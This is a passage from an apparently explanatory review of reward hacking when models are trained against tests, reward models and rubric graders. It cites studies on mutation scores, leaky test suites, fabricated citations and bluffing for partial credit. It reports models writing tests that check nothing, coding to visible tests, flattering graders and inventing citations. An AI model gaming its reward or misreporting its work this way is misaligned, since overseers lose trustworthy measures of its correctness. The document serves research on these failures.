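    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Here are two tests for it:

```python
def test_runs():
    assert delivery_fee(60) is not None
    assert delivery_fee(20) is not None

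def test_values():
    assert delivery_fee(60) == 0
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
```

*Coverage* is the share of the code that the tests run, counted in lines or in branches (the alternative paths at each decision). Each of these tests runs every line and both branches, so each has 100% coverage, but the first would still pass if delivery cost $500.

The *mutation score* catches this difference. A program makes copies of the code with one small fault in each, called mutants, and the score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Five mutants of the delivery function give these results:

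| Fault | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | misses | detects |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | misses | detects |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | misses | detects |
| `>=` becomes `>` | misses | misses |
| `50` becomes `51` | misses | misses |

The first test scores 0% and the second 60%. The last two faults change the fee for an order of exactly $50, so adding a check for that amount would raise the second test's score to 100%. Mutation testing takes longer than measuring coverage because the tests have to run again for every mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them.

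*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some AI-written test suites had 100% coverage but a mutation score of only 4%. This example comes from just one of the 204 problems used, so it doesn't show how often such large gaps occur. The average gap can be much smaller. In *TestDecision* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote tests for 3,909 Python functions, and these averaged 49% line coverage and a 33% mutation score.

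### Do these scores track real bugs?

Mutants are artificial, so a high mutation score is useful only if suites with high scores also tend to find real bugs. Earlier research, mostly on tests written by people, was discouraging. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults because they contain more tests. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the link between coverage and detecting mutants was much weaker among suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues later found much the same for the link between mutation scores and detecting real bugs.

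*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited both results using tests written by 11 language models. The study used 318 Java methods with known bugs from 17 open-source projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings. The models wrote one test suite for each version in each setting, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests.

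When the models had read the corrected code, some coverage measures and the mutation score were useful for comparing how well their tests caught the real bug, even among suites of the same size. Suite size mattered much less than in the earlier studies. But when the models had read the buggy code and their tests were supposed to expose the bug, coverage was not reliable for this comparison. The mutation score doesn't apply there because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

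The delivery function suggests why. If a programmer types `>` instead of `>=`, a model writing tests from that code may well conclude that a $50 order costs $5 to deliver and write a test that expects this. The test runs every line and passes, but it will fail once someone fixes the bug. Zhao and colleagues reviewed earlier evaluations of AI-written tests and found only one that had considered buggy code, so most published coverage figures give little evidence of whether a model's tests would find bugs already in the code.

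### What both scores miss

The second test gets a perfect score on both measures once the check for $50 is added, but it never tries a negative or missing total. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. About a fifth of the tests failed to compile or run successfully. For the rest, the researchers listed the unusual inputs and rarely used paths that should be tested for each function, and checked which ones the tests covered.

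Average coverage was above 93% for true-or-false inputs, but the tests tried a null (missing) value in only 34.8% of the cases that called for one, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They did even worse on code that handles errors, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for blocks that catch an error and 0.31 for the default option in a list of cases. Their assertions were strong on average, but weaker when a function returned an object with several properties or was supposed to raise an error.

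The same gaps appeared to a lesser degree in 700 simpler functions, so complexity isn't the only cause. Shi and colleagues compare the gaps to human testers' habit of concentrating on normal inputs. However, the researchers' own lists come from the code, so they could miss a requirement the programmer forgot altogether, such as free delivery for members.

### Rewarding a model for the tests it writes

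A coverage reward gives the two delivery tests the same score when both pass. But it can favor the empty test, because a test that expects an exact value fails if the model gets that value wrong. Suppose a failing test scores 0 and the model works out both fees correctly 90% of the time. With the coverage reward, the empty test always scores 1 and the other averages 0.9. If the reward is the mutation score instead, the empty test scores 0 and the other averages 0.54.

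*CHORUS* (2026) uses a reward of the first kind to train a model to write test inputs for computer chip designs. The reward is 1 plus the coverage if the run produces a valid report, and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable when the model's job is to exercise the design, but the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone checks the outputs.

Training on coverage doesn't necessarily make tests worse at finding bugs. TestDecision rewards each new test for the coverage it adds and penalizes tests that don't run. Models that were trained this way and built test suites step by step found 58–95% more bugs than the untrained versions.

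Much of that gain probably comes from having more tests that work. In a pilot study, only about 9–18% of the tests from three untrained models ran successfully. The full method made that rate four to seven times as high, but the number of bugs found didn't quite double, so each working test found fewer bugs on average. The assertions may have become weaker, or later tests may just have had fewer bugs left to find.

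Prompting experiments without training give a clearer hint that coverage reports can lead a model to check less. In *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a model revises tests using reports on coverage and surviving mutants. Without the mutant reports, its mutation score fell by 9% while branch coverage rose by 5.5%. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) used real Java bugs. A version that received only coverage reports had slightly higher coverage than one that received no details of the mutants, but it found 34% of the bugs instead of 40%.

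*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides the closest comparison in training. Its simpler reward gave a test full marks whenever correct code passed, so even an empty test would earn full marks. Its main reward also depended on whether wrong code failed. The two rates at which wrong code got past the tests were 42.2% and 14.7% with the simpler reward, and 36.5% and 9.1% with the main reward. This is modest grade-three evidence, though the faulty reward was for passing rather than coverage.

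A model can write tests that check nothing when those tests determine its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) lists what models did in that situation, including printing values instead of checking them and writing comparison functions that never report a mismatch.

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model directly for detecting faults. The model writes one test at a time and earns points only for mutants that none of its earlier tests detected. It loses points for a working test that detects nothing new, and the penalty grows as the suite gets longer.

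In one exercise, a program must determine whether rotating a list can put it in order. One mutant skips rotations by a single place. The starting model, CodeRM-8B, missed this fault because it tested longer lists that needed either no rotation or a rotation by more than one place. The trained model tested [2, 1], which needs a rotation by exactly one place. On HumanEval+, a collection of 164 Python problems, training raised the mutation score from 45.5% to 74.0% and cut the average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1.

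That large gain led to a much smaller improvement when Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs. The chosen program was correct for 48.8% of problems, up from 45.7%, a difference of five problems. With 20 candidates, the difference was two problems. The mutation score is also a proxy, because a test can detect many artificial faults without catching the mistakes that models make.

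In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) base 80% of the basic reward on the mutation score and the rest on tests passing on correct code. They leave out coverage because they expect it to encourage assertions such as "is not None". The model writes the whole suite at once, and two additions to the reward favor short suites and credit the individual tests that detect faults. The table shows results, in percent, for versions of one 4-billion-parameter model. The third column uses incorrect programs that people had submitted to coding contests.

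| Training | Mutation score | Wrong contest programs caught | Lines covered | Tests that pass on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| Basic reward only | 18.9 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 |
| MIST-RL | 31.3 | 32.4 | 49.1 | 72.7 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9 | 44.6 | 63.1 | 68.8 |

The contest programs are the best evidence that the model learned more than how to detect artificial faults. Coverage also rose even though training didn't reward it, which makes sense because a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. As with TestDecision, part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from more of the tests working. But Ockhamareto caught more faults than MIST-RL with a slightly smaller share of working tests, so its tests must have checked more. The comparison somewhat favors Ockhamareto, because only the first five tests counted and its training puts the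 strongest ones first. Nearly a third of its tests fail on correct code, which would be a nuisance for anyone using them.

Tests that check little can clearly earn a coverage reward, and rewarding detected faults works well. But neither MIST-RL nor Ockhamareto trained a matching model on coverage alone, so the evidence that training on coverage makes tests check less is still indirect.

### Weak tests as a reward for code

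Tests also serve as the reward when a model learns to write programs. Someone other than the model usually supplies these tests, and if they are weak, some wrong programs earn full reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Zhang tested what such errors do to training. MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems using the original tests as the reward, then repeated the training using only the extra tests. Each version had five 400-step runs with GRPO, using the same problems, random seeds and computing budget. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, including the largest acceptable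 loss of 1.5 percentage points.

On 292 problems that neither version had trained on, the models trained with the extra tests did better by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). That rules out, with reasonable confidence, a loss of 1.5 points from training without the extra tests. Scoring also used the extra tests, which should have helped the models trained on them. But training improved both versions by only about 2 to 3 points, so a loss of 0.74 points, the upper end of the interval, would be a sizeable part of the gain.

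The weak tests rewarded many bad programs. Of the rewarded answers, 2,821 (about 15%) passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Not all of these were wrong, because some extra tests were faulty or used inputs the problem didn't allow. Zhang checked every case under written rules and confirmed 47.6% as wrong code (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%).

Zhang could also predict where this would happen. Before training, the untrained model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and Zhang measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang repeated the study with two other small models:

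| Result | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual errors | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Excess of wrongly rewarded answers on problems flagged in advance | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Wrongly rewarded answers confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Advantage of training with the extra tests, on flagged problems held out of training | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | positive but unclear |

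The analysis in the last row was not preregistered. It hints at some damage for Qwen on the most vulnerable problems, but the DeepSeek result is in the opposite direction.

Training didn't make the models exploit the weak tests more. For Qwen, the share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Preregistered runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no increase either, although the Llama runs could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. The models already gave most of the characteristic wrong answers before training. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and didn't teach new ones.

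This is a grade-two finding with a null result at grade three. In about 12% of Qwen's groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the extra tests, so the reward favored only answers that failed them. Most other groups also had correct answers, which earned the same reward. The models were also very small by current standards, and the problems were short.

By contrast, *hacktrace* (2026) reports that in seven of ten baseline runs, the model ended up passing 90–100% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of the full set. A likely reason is that a model that can see the tests can write code for those particular cases, which is much easier than solving the problem. Zhang searched for such tricks and found none.

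### Random errors and repeated errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate a fair number of checker errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, a program occasionally swapped passes and fails for every answer in a group, and it drew new errors each time the problem came up.

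When 20% of groups were corrupted, the average score on new problems stayed within 1 point of the score with clean results, though the interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score was 2 points lower than with clean results at 30% corruption, and much lower at 40% and above.

The arithmetic explains why so much noise does so little harm. Swapping every result in a group reverses the relative scores that GRPO assigns. If this happens with probability *p*, the average relative score is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. At 20% that is 0.6, so training still pushes in the right direction on average, only more weakly. At 50% the push disappears. (With random swaps, 1 − 2*p* is also the value of *J*, the difference between acceptance rates in the first section.)

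Errors affecting individual answers lowered the model's best score more than errors affecting whole groups. The best score was 0.864 with 10% of answers corrupted, 0.891 with corrupted groups, and 0.900 with clean results. It fell to 0.704 when the tests were replaced with a small AI judge, whose mistakes depend on the answer.

Weak tests make the same error every time. If a problem's tests accept a particular wrong program, that program and a correct one both earn a reward of 1 on every run, and more training can't average the error away. If the errors were random and flipped 20% of results, the wrong program would earn 0.2 on average and the correct one 0.8. When the wrong program is easier to write, the model will find it more often, and training will reinforce it more often than the correct one. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

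According to Zhang, Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic experiments that random errors were fairly harmless, but when the checker repeatedly accepted the same kinds of wrong answer, training either stalled below its potential or collapsed. The damage depended more on which errors the checker made than on how many. Zhang's own results show that persistent errors can also be nearly harmless, at least over a few hundred steps. An error rate alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a checker is good enough. A developer also needs to know whether the errors repeat and whether the wrong answers are easier to produce than the right ones.

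### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a persistent error turns into reward hacking. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, which is also the average reward, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *q*). Since training always raises *p* in their model, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

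$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers overall.

Suppose the tests accept 50% of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After more training, the tests accept 60%, and the reward rises by 10 points whether or not the model has improved. If 20% of the accepted answers are now wrong, 48% of all answers are correct, so the model has improved even though the tests accept more wrong answers. If 30% are wrong, only 42% of all answers are correct, and the model has gotten worse.

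In Zhang's experiment, *q* hardly changed, so the left side was close to zero and correctness rose with the reward. In the seven bad hacktrace runs, *q* ended at about 98%.

Whether *q* grows depends partly on its current size, because each update pushes the model toward wrong answers in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. If whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favors the accepted wrong answers, *q* grows faster, but if it favors the correct ones strongly enough, *q* shrinks.

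Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem. Their proof compares two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training runs the same way and produces the same record. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish them, however much data it has. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with its own knowledge of what a correct program looks like, such as a person reading the code.

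One remedy is to check some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In a test with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, in which an AI judge examines code that has passed the tests and gives it zero reward if it seems to cheat. AI judges also look for gaps in the tests.

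Developers could use Zhang's method of predicting errors to decide where to look first. About half of the wrongly rewarded answers came from 18 of the 250 problems, so someone could repair those tests by hand. Some of the 18 are on the list only because the extra tests reject correct code, so replacing their tests with the larger set would be risky.

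## Reward models and AI graders that credit the appearance of support

Test suites can't grade open-ended answers such as medical explanations or literature reviews, so developers often train a model against another model's judgment. The judging model is usually given only the answer, without the cited sources, so a citation can earn credit whether or not it supports the claim.

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People, or another AI system, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. In the standard version, if answers A and B score *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*, the predicted probability that A wins is

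$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A reward model learns from comparisons in which people choose between answers, and a one-point lead in its score means a predicted 73% chance of being chosen. The comparisons don't record why anyone chose an answer. If people like answers with sources but rarely open the sources, the reward model can learn to give points for having them.

An *AI grader* is usually a general language model with instructions, often including a rubric whose items carry different weights. The score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. An answer that satisfies items worth 5 and 2 but misses one worth 3 scores 0.7.

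Suppose the assistant from the first section cites the real paper, "Exercise and sleep in healthy adults", whose participants only exercised in the morning. The answer doesn't mention that limit, so either kind of judge would score it as if the paper supported the claim, unless the judge had memorized the paper. Developers can avoid this by giving the judge the source text. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) checks whether the retrieved snippets support each claim, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares models for this kind of task.

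### How judges react to references

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. Human researchers with access to the cited sources had picked the better answer in each pair. Four AI judges then compared the same pairs without access to the sources, although they were instructed to assess the "appropriate use of citations".

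The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer grew by one standard deviation. The analysis adjusts for length and differences in content.

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | no clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | no clear effect |
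| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model, penalized extra citations most heavily, so not all reward models reward quantity. However, these are correlations across answers that differ in many ways. Adding references to new papers would also raise both the number and the variety of sources, which pull the score in opposite directions.

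Hou and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on 169 other pairs, altering one answer's reference list but not its text. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the links, so that each title led to a different source on the list, lowered the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the judges. Swapping the links is the change most like citing a real but irrelevant source, and a judge that can't open links has little chance of noticing it.

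Random past years lowered scores more than future years did, even though future years are plainly impossible. One explanation is that the random years made the sources look old. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favor answers labeled as recent and rarely mention the label when they explain their verdicts. A judge's explanation may therefore not reveal why it gave credit.

References can also make a model more suspicious. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added appeals to authority to wrong answers. The appeals swayed reasoning models more on factual questions than on questions of preference, where the judges' accuracy sometimes rose. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with and without citations, and measured errors in their responses. Invented citations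 raised the error rate on true claims for all seven models, by 3 to 22 points, and real citations raised it for six. For three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, invented citations also lowered the error rate on false claims, as if the citations made the models doubt any claim they accompanied.

A direct test of graders would be to add a citation to a real but irrelevant paper to an otherwise unchanged answer and see whether the score rises. None of these four studies does that, so they don't show how often such a citation would raise the score.

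### Invented citations after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies a cruder failure, citations to works that don't exist. A grader that credits these doesn't even check that the cited works exist, which a reference lookup could do.

The study used 900 questions, split evenly among US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. For each domain, 100 questions called for well-known works, 100 for real but rarely cited ones, and 100 concerned works that don't exist, so any citation for them would be invented. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model.

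The twelve open-weight checkpoints were saved versions of three models, Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, at four stages of training. The first was the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The others were saved after fine-tuning on worked examples, after training on preferences, and after the last step before release. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers in total. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one allowed uncertainty, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

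The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation:

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to the base models. Length explains only part of the rise, because asking post-trained models for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking them for a longer answer.

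When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped giving any, rather than choosing them more carefully. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, went from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the difference was 41.5 points.

Some of the rise also comes from the counting method, because an answer counts if it contains even one invented citation. If each citation independently had a 50% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation would count half the time and an answer with two would count 75% of the time.

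Fabrication also rose with training, from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage for the rarely cited works. Most of the rise appeared early. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after fine-tuning on examples, and about 17 times after both later stages. Fine-tuning on examples uses no reward, so reward hacking can't have directly caused that first jump, though the examples may have taught the models to cite whether or not they knew a source.

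The results did not confirm Naboulsi's prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply for rarely cited works, where a source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose about 9% more per stage for these works than for well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 2% less to 21% more. That design had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect Naboulsi had planned for. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated difference was slightly negative.

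To test whether a carelessly designed reward would favor this behavior, Naboulsi trained a preference model on Tülu answers using only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. When the model compared answers from OLMo's base and final versions, it preferred the final version's 86% of the time. That rate fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference came almost entirely from the number of citations.

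That second comparison can't establish much about the other three features. Of its 904 pairs, 856 were ties, presumably because neither answer had citations. The preference model was also built for the study and didn't train any of the checkpoints. The comparison shows that a reward could favor the post-trained models' tendency to cite more, but some judges wouldn't, since Skywork gave lower scores for extra citations.

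The measurements are rough too. An AI judge decided whether most of the doubtful citations were real, and it caught 78% of the invented ones in a sample that Naboulsi alone labeled by hand. The original plan accepted any citation that a database lookup had matched, but only 12 of 20 such matches in the sample were right, so the judge re-examined 6,852 of them. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points. The effect is large either way, but the exact rates could easily be wrong by several points.

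The simplest rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that complies with a request for two citations but can't look them up will invent some, even if no reward ever favored fake ones. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which the study doesn't do. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

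The study also had a category for real works that don't support the claim, but the judge never used it, so the results cover only invented citations.

### Learning to persuade the evaluator

The idea that a model might learn to look right to its evaluator is older than AI graders. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model's outputs more convincing to people without making them more accurate. They called this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Naboulsi considers it the closest earlier result.

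Naboulsi also describes a more recent experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model in 80 environments chosen because they were known to be open to reward hacking. The model often reasoned about how it would be graded, and in 27% of episodes it showed signs of flattering the grader. Many standard alignment tests still rated it about as well as the starting model. Because of how the environments were chosen, the 27% is a poor guide to ordinary training.

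Rewarding a model for making references doesn't always produce empty ones. *ReFIne* (2025) rewarded a model for referring back to earlier sections of its own answer. The model could have done this with stock phrases, but Claude Opus judged that 91.8% to 98.0% of the references used the content they pointed to. This is probably because the material was a few lines above and easy to use, whereas finding a paper that supports a difficult claim takes much more work.

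### Rubric items that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied only the grader between training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rechecked the answers but was not used in training.

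Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the rubric items that the grader credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the grader newly credits four items of equal weight and the whole panel rejects three, the rate is 75%.

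| Questions | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of this is ordinary error. In tests before training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical items and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel accepted about 25% of the untrained model's medical items, so the weak grader would have credited about 28%. More than a third of those credits would have been wrong, which is close to the 39% at the start. By the same calculation, about 18% of the strong grader's credits would have been wrong, which is within its range throughout training. So on the medical questions, only the rise under the weak grader still needs explaining.

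Even that rise might exaggerate how much the model learned to exploit the grader. Once the model has made most of the genuine improvements it can, a larger share of the new credits will be errors. An item that the grader credits, drops and credits again also counts as new each time.

The scores are stronger evidence. On the medical questions, the weak grader's reward kept rising, while the panel's score went from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 and then fell to 0.360. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. The two runs differed only in the grader, so this is good grade-three evidence, although the researchers trained just one model per setting. The exploitation rate also rose with 14- and 32-billion-parameter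 models.

A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of answers can still fail when it is used to train a model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a maths grader to be more accurate, but a model in training learned to fool it with single symbols and gibberish.

### Present but inadequate

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by what had gone wrong:

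| Problem | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| The answer met only part of the requirement | 36.0% |
| The answer was on a related point or the right topic, but didn't meet the requirement | 29.4% |
| The required claim was missing, and the grader inferred it | 17.9% |
| The main claim was there without the required reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% |

In about 82% of cases, the answer contained something relevant that fell short. Suppose a rubric item requires an answer to state that evening exercise doesn't delay sleep and to name a trial that tested this. A weak grader might give full credit to an answer that makes the statement but names a trial of morning exercise, since both parts seem to be there.

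The mix of problems hardly changed during training and was similar for the two graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The model seems to have produced more near misses of the same kinds rather than new kinds. GPT-5.4 wrote the diagnoses under instructions to describe the requirement that the grader had failed to enforce, not the missing content. This may have made some plain omissions look like near misses.

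A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. On the medical questions, the researchers compared the model trained with the strong grader against the original. Panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

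Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including material. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Adding material was an easy way to gain points, as it was with filler claims.

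The comparison without the rubric somewhat favored the original model, because the researchers told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects the researchers' choice. They also didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubric's weights and the worse answers is only a correlation.

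### When an unproved claim pays

When a rubric gives partial credit for an unsupported claim, a model can either find support or settle for the partial credit. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when training pushes a model to settle.

In one task, a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns *r* if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any evidence, so it can always earn *b* by bluffing that a buggy function is correct.

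Suppose the model finds a valid failing input with probability *p*. An honest attempt then earns *pr* on average. In a GRPO group of *n* answers to a buggy function, *k* of them bluffs, a bluff's expected lead over the group average is

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr)$$

In every group that contains both kinds of answer, training favors the bluff if *b* is larger than *pr* and the honest attempt if *pr* is larger. If a citation reward gives 1 for a supported claim and 0.5 for an unsupported one, looking for support has a higher expected reward than bluffing only if it succeeds more than half the time. This is the comparison from the toy calculation in the first section, except that here the success rate can change during training.

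Most of the experiments use logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model can claim that it does and earn *b* without a valid proof, or it can prove that it doesn't and earn *r*. The researchers trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with *r* set to 1.39 times *b*:

| | Original version | Version first trained only on valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
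| Proofs accepted before training (*p*) | 66% | 77% |
| Average pay for an honest attempt | 0.92*b* | 1.07*b* |
| Honest verdicts before training | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Honest verdicts after 160 steps, in three runs | 20–47% | 78–82% |

The version that was better at producing proofs bluffed much less under the same reward. Its extra training had also made its answers consistent on puzzles where the goal does follow. This helps too, because a model still learning to answer "it follows" on those puzzles also becomes more likely to give that answer when it's a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov account for this spillover by adding a term *κ* to their condition, so that honesty increases when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1 + *κ*, with *p* weighted toward puzzles on which the model still gives both answers. The spillover fades as training continues.

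The "race" in the title is between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts getting better. When honest attempts initially earned 0.95*b*, all four runs became less honest and then recovered to 68–85%. As a control, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average at the start but no reward for better proofs. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker stayed honest or recovered. Training can therefore stay honest or recover even when bluffs initially earn slightly more than honest attempts, if the reward checks the honest answers and the model can still improve.

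The collapsed models retained the information needed to answer honestly. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activations, and it still separated the two kinds of puzzle well in ten collapsed models.

Raising *r* isn't a complete solution. When honest attempts initially earned three times as much reward as bluffs, two code models began calling correct functions buggy, and by the end they recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for checked evidence at first, then reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. Their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds are based on one run at each end, so a developer would need to measure *p* again for a larger model or a different task.
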